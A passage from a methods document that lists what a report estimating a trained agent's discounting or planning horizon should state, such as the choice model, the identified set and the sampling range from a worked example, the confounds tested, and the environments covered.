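- The choice model, including how the software selected the recorded actions and whether the temperature was known or fitted. If the discounting is not exponential, the report should also specify whether the agent is resolute, naïve or sophisticated.
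- The identified set under each plausible reward and choice model. In the worked example, this is a horizon of 29 to 58 steps under the weaker assumption about choices and a single value under the soft-optimal model.
- The sampling range, which was 46 to 55 steps in the example, along with the number of independent choices or episodes behind it. Combining this range with the identified set would hide whether more data could narrow the answer.
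- The confounds tested, how the analyst tested them, and which ones remain untested. The training discount should appear separately from the estimate, with the calibration results for both trained and exactly solved agents.
- The environments covered, including the delays and reward sizes in the fit, those in the held-out tests, and the range on which the agent trained. The worked example supports predictions for delays of tens of steps, but it contains no evidence about how the agent would treat a reward 1,000 steps away.
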